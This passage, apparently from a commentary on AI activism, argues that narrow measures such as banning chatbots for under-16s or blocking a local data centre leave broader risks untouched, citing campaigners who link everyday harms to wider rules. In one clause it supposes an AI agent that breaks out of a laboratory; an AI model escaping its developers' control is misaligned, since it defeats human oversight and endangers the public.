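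The government might also just ban chatbots for under-16s, which could protect children but would do nothing about an agent that breaks out of a laboratory. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say campaigners must deliberately connect each everyday harm to broader rules. The data centre protests carry the same risk. A town that blocks a data centre protects its water and electricity bills, but the company may build it in the next county and train the same model there.
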